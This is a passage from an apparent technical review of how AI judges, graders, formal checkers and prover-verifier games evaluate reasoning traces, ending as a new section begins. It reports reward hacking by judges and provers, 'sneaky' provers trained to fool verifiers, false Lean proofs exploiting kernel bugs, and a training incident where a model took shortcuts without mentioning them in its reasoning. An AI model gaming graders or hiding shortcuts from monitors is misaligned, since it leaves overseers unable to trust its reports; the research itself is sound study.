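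The same 72-billion-parameter model scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify's version of the task. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of them asking for a proof or another open-ended response, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts accepted 1,080 of the 1,860 steps. They required each step to be correct and adequately justified, so they rejected steps that cited a theorem without showing that it applied. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

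In the benchmark, a judge must label every step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, or find the first error. The main score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect items as the *ProcessBench* F1 does.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
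| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 had the highest scores of the 29 judges in this October 2025 comparison. Newer models have since replaced it, so today's best judges probably do better.

Weak judges fail mainly by accepting almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of incorrect ones, as calculated from its score of 18.4 and average accuracy of 54.3%. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 88% of correct steps and caught 78% of incorrect ones. In one solution, Gemini proved that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The experts marked the step wrong, but the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without comment.

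GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it had to label every step and a program picked the first one marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this makes a model inspect each step more closely. Labeling every step this way helped most of the stronger judges but lowered the scores of several weaker ones.

Longer reasoning also helped. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote of up to 16 quick judgments barely changed the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

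Checking a solution still seems easier than writing one. On nearly every problem, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude labelled a larger share of steps correctly when judging their own solutions than they had got right when writing them. But Claude could do well on this measure by approving most steps, and Gemini's own errors were the hardest for it to catch.

### Graders for whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so a reward for proofs has to come from judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs, then used it to train another model to write them. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. It applies one general rubric to every proof, whereas Mang and colleagues used problem-specific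 marking schemes against miracle steps.

The team collected 17,503 problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample. If the expert's score is *s* and the grader's is *s′*, reinforcement learning gives the grader the reward

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that its report follows the required format. This reward ignores the faults in the report. Suppose that a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero and the expert gives it 0. The grader earns full reward if it also gives 0, even if it approves the division and complains about a gap that doesn't exist.

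The team therefore trained a second grader to read the first one's report. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score, and it learned to do this from reports that mathematicians had scored. Its score for the report, $R_{\text{meta}}$, multiplies the original reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The grader that reported an imaginary gap now gets no reward if the second grader scores its report 0. With this change, the average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Both quality figures came from the second grader, and the first was trained to score well with it, so the improvement may partly reflect the second grader's biases.

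The proof writer gets a reward from the same system. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its total reward is

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

again only if the format is right. $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the writer's own score came to it, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the writer admits this with a good explanation, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims a perfect 1, it earns at most 0.50. For a worthless proof, an honest assessment earns 0.24 and a claim of perfection earns nothing. Before this training, the writer tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws in them.

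As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new training examples. The team automated the labelling of new proofs by collecting many independent reports on each one and having the second grader review every reported fault several times. A proof received the lowest score given in any report if the second grader confirmed enough of the reports giving that score. It received a 1 if the second grader confirmed no faults, and the team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

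The strongest evidence that the system works comes from mathematicians outside this loop of models, who graded the final proofs. They credited the system with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the highest human score was 90. The system used a lot of computation, refining a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds and stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. These results show that training against a grader can produce sound proofs, but not how often the grader passes unsound ones.

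### Ranking traces with the right answer

A judge can also compare several traces that all pass the answer check. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tried this with a model that answers questions about images. With an answer-only reward, the model's traces increasingly contradicted its answers. In one example, the trace derived −11, but the model answered 10, which matched the key.

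Their method collects eight attempts at a question and removes those with wrong answers. A judge reads the *K* attempts that remain and ranks them by quality, with ties allowed. If an attempt beats *b* others and ties with *c*, its raw score is

$$\tilde s=\frac{b+\tfrac12 c}{K-1}.$$

The method then subtracts the average raw score from each raw score and adds the result to the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. If A comes first, B and C tie for second, and D comes last, their raw scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A wrong answer still gets 0, which is never more than a right answer gets.

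The comparison used the average of five benchmarks. The stricter score doesn't count a correct answer if a model, in a separate assessment, judged that the trace supported a different conclusion or failed to justify the answer.

| Training | Right answers | After deduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer-only reward | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With a process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
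| With a judge scoring each trace | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| With a judge ranking the traces | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Almost all the gain from the answer-only reward disappeared under the stricter score. Ranking traces as a group preserved the gain and needed fewer calls to the judge than scoring each trace separately. It also gave more consistent rewards when Jia and colleagues repeated the judging, probably because the judge applied a single standard to the whole group.

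The results are better evidence of consistency than of validity. The stricter score mainly tests whether a trace leads to its stated answer, and an invalid argument can do that. The ranking judge also had no access to the images. The judge that scored traces separately had instructions not to penalize plausible descriptions of an unseen image, so a trace that misread a graph could still score well. Because ranking is relative, the least bad trace in a group earns extra reward even if all of them are invalid.

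### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's verdict is a final answer, and its explanation is a reasoning trace. If training rewards only the verdict, the explanation can be unsound even when the verdict is right, just as a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this in judges that read two responses to a request and choose the better one.

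Rationale consistency measures how well a model judge's reasons match the reasons people wrote for their own comparisons. GPT-5 broke the human reasons into separate points. The judge lists its reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matches them one to one with the human points. The score is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

One request was for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert preferred the second response, and noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second response. The o3 model counted the characters and made three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini made none of them, and praised the second response for its emoji and for describing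 itself as under 100 characters.

Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on the main test and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A judge can earn the reward without the extra work of finding and checking evidence.

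Their remedy multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. The second part is average precision,

$$R_{\text{reasons}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k,$$

where *n* is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. It would be lower if the matching reasons came later in the list. A wrong verdict reduces the total to zero.

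With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on the main test but only to 25.3% on creative writing. Verdicts also improved, with a 14-billion-parameter judge scoring 79.1% instead of 70.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, its verdicts contradicted them. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar combination, rewarding a judge only when its verdict is right and a second model accepts its reasoning.

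Wang and colleagues call the original problem "deceptive alignment", but their results show shortcuts, not an attempt to deceive. Matching the human points is also an imperfect test of sound reasons, because a judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that the annotator missed and full credit for repeating an annotator's mistake. Wang and colleagues studied preferences between responses, and judges that check the steps of a proof may behave differently, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* added its second grader to prevent the same failure.

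Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments on using weaker judges to supervise stronger models test whether a judge correctly rejects a flawed solution, and few test whether the judge found the actual flaw. Their datasets record what each error is so that researchers can check both.

Adding a second grader to check the first one's reasons helps only if there is a separate reason to trust the second. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the second grader was trained on reports that mathematicians had scored, and its task was easier because it only had to confirm faults that the first grader had already found. But a grader that checks only reported faults won't notice any that the first grader left out.

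### When agreement is evidence

Suppose half of the steps in a set of traces are sound, and a judge accepts 90% of the sound steps and 20% of the unsound ones. A step it accepts is sound with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If a second judge has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, both accept 81% of sound steps and 4% of unsound ones, so a step that both accept is sound with probability 95%.

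Suppose half of the errors each judge misses always fool both. Both judges then accept 11% of the unsound steps, and the probability falls to 88%. If they share every mistake, the second verdict adds no information and the probability stays at 82%.

Repeated checks by one model can all miss the same flaw. If each of 64 checks independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of flaws are of a kind the model never notices, a flawed proof has about a 5% chance of passing all 64, and more checks would hardly reduce that.

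Different language models can miss the same errors because they learn from similar text and often from one another's outputs. In Hard2Verify, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in other models' solutions. All three judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested overlooked the changed number, so a unanimous verdict from them would have been weak evidence. Wang and colleagues found that two models gave almost identical rationale consistency scores. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on which model does the matching, but the scores could still be wrong if both models are too lenient in the same way.

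Judges also stop being independent when one sees another's opinion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges that could inspect a database both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One of them had also read a note in which a supposed expert falsely claimed that the task had failed, and it marked the task as failed despite its own evidence.

Agreement is more convincing when the checkers work in different ways. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts on steps of logical reasoning with those of logic solvers, which are programs that determine mechanically whether a statement follows from others. The model and the solvers agreed on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps for which the solvers gave a definite result. Fluent wording doesn't affect a solver, so it is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes, but few subjects allow such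 a comparison.

Developers can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap by testing both on traces with known errors. If each judge misses 20% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, about 4% of the errors should be missed by both. If that share is closer to 20%, the second judge catches few of the errors that the first missed.

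## Steps written as claims that a program can check

Calculators and logic solvers can't read ordinary prose, so developers can train a model to write its steps in a fixed form that a program can read and test.

### Chess moves with stated reasons

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their version verifiable process supervision (VPS) and test it mainly on chess. The model sees a position, writes an analysis and names the best move. The rules determine whether a move captures a piece or gives check, and the chess engine Stockfish can estimate each side's chance of winning.

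The first stage is fine-tuning on 10,000 traces that a program wrote from Stockfish's analyses. Each trace covers the engine's top three moves. For each move, it gives any capture, check or forced mate, along with the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning, always in the same wording. This stage teaches the model where to put each claim, and the next stage rewards it for correct claims.

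During reinforcement learning, a program finds the claims by their wording and gives each kind a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. A claim about a check is simply right or wrong. A claimed win rate gets partial credit, depending on how many percentage points *d* separate it from the engine's figure:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 0.1\\ 1-\dfrac{d-0.1}{9.9} & 0.1<d\le 10\\ 0 & d>10.\end{cases}$$

If the engine gives a win rate of 87%, a claim of 84% scores 0.71, and a claim of 75% or a missing claim scores 0. Another check is whether the chosen move has the highest win rate claimed in the trace.

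The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format and $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the final move, using a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The constant λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets how much the reasoning counts.

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for the model's weaker skills. Each weight is proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, where $\mu_k$ is a running average of the model's recent scores on one kind of claim. A smaller $T$ concentrates the weight more sharply on the weakest skills. A minimum weight keeps any skill from dropping out. The model soon learned to recognize checks, so their weight fell from 1/7 to 0.05 within 20 training steps. Predicting the continuation stayed hard, and its weight had risen to 0.24 by the end.

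Kim and colleagues compared VPS with answer-only training, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. In the table, win-rate error is the average gap between the claimed win rate and the engine's. Consistency is the share of positions where the chosen move had the highest claimed win rate.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
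| Then answer-only reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

The positions had 27 legal moves on average, so finding the best move half the time takes skill. Answer-only training and VPS taught this skill equally well, but answer-only training made the written analysis worse, while VPS improved it.

Some of the damage came from claims the model left out, because the evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. After answer-only training, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero. This suggests that it had stopped writing usable win rates, as one would expect when the claims earn no reward.

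VPS also had an advantage in this comparison because it rewarded the same quantities the table measures. Kim and colleagues therefore had three model judges rate traces from VPS and from answer-only training without the fixed format, at equal move accuracy. The VPS traces averaged 3.4 out of 5 and the others 2.6. But the judges had instructions to ignore numerical accuracy when rating relevance and completeness, so the ratings reflect presentation more than truth.

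The judges gave lower ratings to a model trained with another model's verdicts as its process reward. GPT-4o rated its traces 2.2 on average, compared with 3.4 for VPS. The traces often read like someone thinking aloud, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training rewarded this style as if it were careful reasoning. Calling that judge lengthened training by about 25%, while VPS added about 3% because the team had run Stockfish on all the positions beforehand.

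Even after VPS, many of the model's claims were wrong, including claims about facts that anyone who knows the rules can read off the board. The model correctly named the captured piece and its square only 62% of the time, up from 40% after fine-tuning and 22% after answer-only training.

### True sums and the wrong sum

The same team repeated the experiment on GSM8K's grade-school problems with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One check recalculated each sum in the trace, and another compared the final answer with the trace's conclusion.

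| Training | Right answers | Correct sums | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Answer-only reward, no fine-tuning | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then answer-only reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Answer-only training hardly changed arithmetic accuracy here, but final answers matched the traces less often. With only the arithmetic check as a process reward, the model got 90.6% of its sums right and its consistency was 81.7%. With only the consistency check, it got 86.3% of its sums right and its consistency was 86.5%.

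Neither check tests whether a calculation is the right one for the problem. The face-mask solution that Uesato and colleagues quote, with its "2 days in a day", would pass both, because 6 × 2 = 12 is correct and the answer matches the conclusion. The iGSM checker can catch more, but ordinary word problems lack the records it uses.

### Cited figures and labelled code

Financial questions allow a wider set of checks because the numbers come from documents. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-5.4 mini answers questions about company reports. The model cites a source for each number and writes its calculation as an expression. A program confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the numbers, recalculates the expression, and checks the units, scale, company and period. The program has no access to the right answer. The system accepts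 the first attempt that passes, and if the budget is large enough, it can try to repair a failed attempt.

On 1,000 questions, this system reached about 44% accuracy at the highest token budgets, compared with 40% for a single call to the same model. With a budget of only 1,000 tokens, it scored 0.1%, compared with 18% for the single call, because planning used up the tokens before it could answer. The gain at higher budgets isn't due to the checker alone, since the system also planned its searches and could make several attempts.

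Suppose a question asks for the percentage growth in revenue from $80 million to $100 million. The correct answer is 25%, but a model might divide the $20 million increase by $100 million and answer 20%. Both revenue figures are in the report, the division is correct, and the units and years match. The checker has no rule about which figure belongs in the denominator, so the wrong answer could pass.

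Programs can also check claims that accompany an explanation in ordinary prose. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) introduces a format in which a model writes an explanation and then a short claim, such as how a piece of code's running time grows with its input. A program supplies the true value of the claim. During training, a small classifier also tries to predict that value from the model's internal activations over the explanation, and the model learns to make this prediction easier.

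The method made the value easy to read from the activations, but the explanation could still be false. Given code for selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, the model correctly claimed that the time grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. Explanations stated the right running time in about 18% of the cases reviewed, less than the one-third expected from guessing among three options.

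Giving the classifier up to 10,000 times more weight made no difference, because its training signal acts on the activations, not the words. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired the training code with mismatched explanations, and the models were as small as GPT-2. But it shows that a model can produce correct claims, with activations that match them, and still give a false explanation.

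### Proofs that need no trust in their author

The programs described so far check claims one at a time. A proof checker also tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. In Lean, the system most widely used for such work with AI, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. For example, Lean accepts a proof of "*p* and *q*" that combines a proof of *p* with a proof of *q*. It rejects a proof of *p* alone, because that leaves *q* unproved.

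A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check, using a few logical axioms and rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that a human author would skip some steps as obvious, but the kernel needs every step. If every inference passes, it doesn't matter whether the author guessed, searched at random or copied the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 has about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organization that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared "full confidence" in the result.

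That confidence depends on the kernel, which is also software. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It passed only because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. Other programmers have written separate kernels so that one can catch another's mistakes, but this protection is incomplete. The release notes for Lean (2026) explain that one independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Later Lean notes describe another false proof that both programs accepted. Such bugs are rare, and the known proofs that exploited them were built to do so, but a model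 rewarded for passing the checker might stumble on one.

Formal checking has also found errors that human readers had missed for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but in 34 cases the Lean proof departed more substantially from the published arguments.

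The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a key claim in a 1986 proof by Walter fails for a group called PSL₂(49). The theorem still holds, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it by another route. Walter's proof was therefore a false positive, since it reached a true conclusion through a false claim.

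### Does the formal statement mean what was meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what the author meant. A careless translation can therefore let an error pass. Suppose a model cancels the twos in 12/24 and gets 1/4, which is wrong. In Lean, division of whole numbers rounds down, one of several such conventions that *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists. If a translator writes the fractions in 12/24 = 1/4 as whole-number divisions, both sides become 0, and Lean accepts the equation. With rational numbers, Lean would reject it.

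Lean also has to return some value for expressions that have none in ordinary mathematics. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of the least element of an empty set of natural numbers, which Lean defines as 0. A translation of "the smallest prime divisible by 4 is less than 10" can therefore be provable, even though no such prime exists.

A translator can also make a theorem easier without anyone noticing, by adding a condition or weakening the conclusion. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) treats this as the main way automatic translation fails. It instructs the model to leave a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", if it can't prove the faithful version: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of the statements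 from a leading translation system had changed in meaning. Often there is no reference version to compare against. The 227 textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) have no official Lean version, and 18 of them were false as printed or had lost their context.

People can limit the problem by checking only the final statement and its definitions. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude wrote everything else. If an intermediate statement is badly worded but the whole proof still passes, the theorem holds. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check this way because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs a correct definition.

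Experts can still disagree about how to describe a result after a program has checked its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a famous prize problem in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. Rerunning Lean wouldn't settle his objection, because it concerns the description of the result.

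### Does the formal proof match the trace?

Translating a trace from ordinary language into a formal one can also hide its errors. Suppose a trace cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and a model translates this into Lean as the equation 16/64 = 1/4 over the rational numbers. The equation is true, so the model can prove it by a routine calculation. Lean accepts the proof, but the trace is still invalid because the translation left out the bad step. A capable translator makes this more likely because it can repair errors while translating.

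*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests for such repairs by changing a number in an informal proof and checking whether the formal version reflects the change. Lean checks whether the formal proof works, and a model judges whether it matches the informal one. *FaithSieve* (2026) translates a proof one step at a time, which leaves less room for silent repairs. A model then judges whether each Lean statement has the same objects, assumptions and direction of inference as the original step. Both methods rely on a model to compare the formal version with the original text, so the model's mistakes can undo some of the certainty that Lean provides.

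### Claims that no program can test

Outside mathematics, a program can often check only the parts of an argument that matter least. For the void eviction notice, it could confirm that the cited statute exists, that the quotation is accurate and that the landlord gave 14 days' notice instead of 28. But whether the statute covers this kind of tenancy may depend on how courts have read it, and whether the landlord acted reasonably is a matter of judgement.

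Some medical decisions follow explicit rules. Reviewers of clinical trials rate the risk that a trial's design distorted its result, and a program can derive the rating from the answers to a set of questions. But some of the questions require judgement, such as whether the method used to measure the outcome was appropriate. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) therefore also requires the correct supporting evidence from the trial report, and treats a correct rating without it as a "blind guess".

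For general medical questions, there is usually no program that can check the steps, so researchers return to trained models. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used one to score the steps of 64 answers to each exam question. Weighting each answer's vote by these scores improved only slightly on ordinary majority voting, and the gain depended on the model answering the questions.

Steps can also be true and have no bearing on the conclusion. A trace about a drug dose might include a correct calculation of the patient's kidney function, but if the liver clears the drug, that calculation does nothing to justify the dose. A program that checks each claim separately would still accept the calculation. In Lean, an irrelevant step is harmless because the remaining steps still have to prove the theorem.

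A fixed format can leave out the reasoning that matters most. When Kim and colleagues altered the order of the claimed win rates in VPS traces, the model changed its move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% after answer-only training, so its choice of move depended heavily on the written numbers. But the format has no place to explain why one position is rated 87% and another 60%, and the reward doesn't encourage an explanation. A template for medical diagnosis could have the same gap if it included symptoms, test results and a conclusion but omitted why the doctor should prefer that diagnosis to the next most likely one.

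## Training that rewards convincing reasoning

When no program can test a claim, a developer who wants to reward good reasoning has to reward whatever a judge approves of. The judge's approval depends partly on whether the steps seem sound, and partly on features that often accompany soundness, such as fluent sentences, a confident tone and a familiar layout. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and polish is often easier to produce than a correct argument.

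One of the false positives described earlier divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, but still reaches the right answer, 2. Such a trace is shorter and reads more smoothly than a valid one that considers both cases, so a judge that overlooks the error may well score it higher. Checking answers against the key can't correct that score, because both traces end in the right answer.

### Picking the highest score

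Suppose a judge scores a model's traces out of 10 (the numbers are invented). Valid traces make up 60% of the total and get 7. Another 38% contain a flaw that the judge detects, and get 2. The last 2% are polished traces with a flaw that the judge misses, and get 9. The judge is fairly good, since it scores a valid trace above an invalid one 95% of the time.

The developer samples *n* traces and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept trace is valid if the sample contains at least one valid trace and no polished invalid ones, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ.

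| Traces sampled | Chance that the chosen trace is valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.6% |

A little selection helps a lot, because it removes the obvious errors. Heavy selection finds the rare traces that the judge overrates.

Reinforcement learning on the same scores also favors polished invalid traces. The average score is 5.14, so a valid trace is 1.86 points above average and a polished invalid one is 3.86 above. Training makes both more common, but the invalid kind gets about twice the advantage. An answer-only reward would have given both the same score if both reached the right answer.

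Whether a real judge does more good than harm therefore depends on how many flaws it misses and how strongly the training optimizes against it. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, rubric marks increased the number of sound solutions, but the model judge in the chess experiments may have rewarded a thoughtful style rather than sound reasoning.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

One response is to train the judge on text that fools it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

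The work began from the finding that a model's solutions can become less clear even when the reward ignores their text. A model rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably for the model's original solutions, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

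The remedy is a game between two language models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, reads a solution *z* and gives it a score *V*(*z*). Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with a right answer (*z*⁺) and one with a wrong answer (*z*⁻). Its main loss is −log σ(*V*(*z*⁺) − *V*(*z*⁻)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ). The loss falls as the right solution's score rises above the other's.
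2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning on other problems. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", which means writing convincing solutions with right answers, or "sneaky", which means writing convincing solutions with wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models then return to their initial state, and the next round begins.

The prover's reward starts from *V′*, the verifier's score minus the average for the batch:

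$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose four solutions have *V′* scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and that the first has a right answer and the second a wrong one. The rewards would be 2, −1, −1 and −1 for a helpful prover, and −2, 1, −1 and −1 for a sneaky one. The last two solutions are unconvincing, so they get −1 whatever their answers. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave priority to whether the answer was right or wrong, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

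Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and were correct much more often. The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The team was surprised that text written for a small model also became easier for people to check.

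The verifier also became harder to fool. When the team trained new provers to attack it, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget resisted every attack after the initial round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. One with a thousandth of the budget remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the budget. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

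The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on answers, a drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They admit that the comparison may exaggerate the drop, since they could have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, the same pattern as in the table above, but with a real judge. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the collapse in later rounds, but people did not become measurably better at judging the solutions.

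The game labels solutions right or wrong by their final answers, so it doesn't teach the verifier to catch bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. A solution that turns 16/64 into 1/4 by cancelling the sixes counts as right, so the verifier learns to score it highly and the helpful prover earns a reward for writing it. The sneaky prover never supplies such examples, because its solutions must end in a wrong answer. The contractors' better judgments suggest that the solutions became clearer, not that fewer of them reached right answers through bad reasoning. The experiment also used only one easy dataset and readers who were in a hurry.

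The later *DeepSeekMath-V2* had no sneaky role, but avoided this gap by starting from mathematicians' scores for whole proofs, so its grader could learn to reject a bad proof of a true theorem. Scores of that quality are much harder to get outside mathematics.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Approval can also change what a trace reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts discussed in the traces would therefore have overstated the improvement.

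The penalty applied to the text, and a model can avoid such a penalty by changing either what it does or what it writes. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also avoids using the output of its monitors (programs and models that watch for misconduct) as a training signal, according to its safety report, which thezvi quotes at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

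A model could escape the penalty by staying silent, but to earn a reward for valid steps, it has to write an argument that works. A good validity check would give a low score to a trace with no derivation, because such a trace doesn't justify its answer. If the check is reliable, the reader gets a sound argument, whether or not the model used it to reach the answer.

The two interventions are closer when the trace is supposed to be a record of what the model did. If a model writes "73 looks familiar from an old contest, so I'll answer 73", that may be an accurate account, but it doesn't justify the answer and should fail a validity check. If the model learns to write a clean derivation instead, the trace becomes valid but may become less faithful, and even a perfect judge of validity would reward the change. The incident is therefore strong evidence against treating rewarded text as a record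 of what the model did, but much weaker evidence against training models to write sound arguments.

### Hints that go unmentioned

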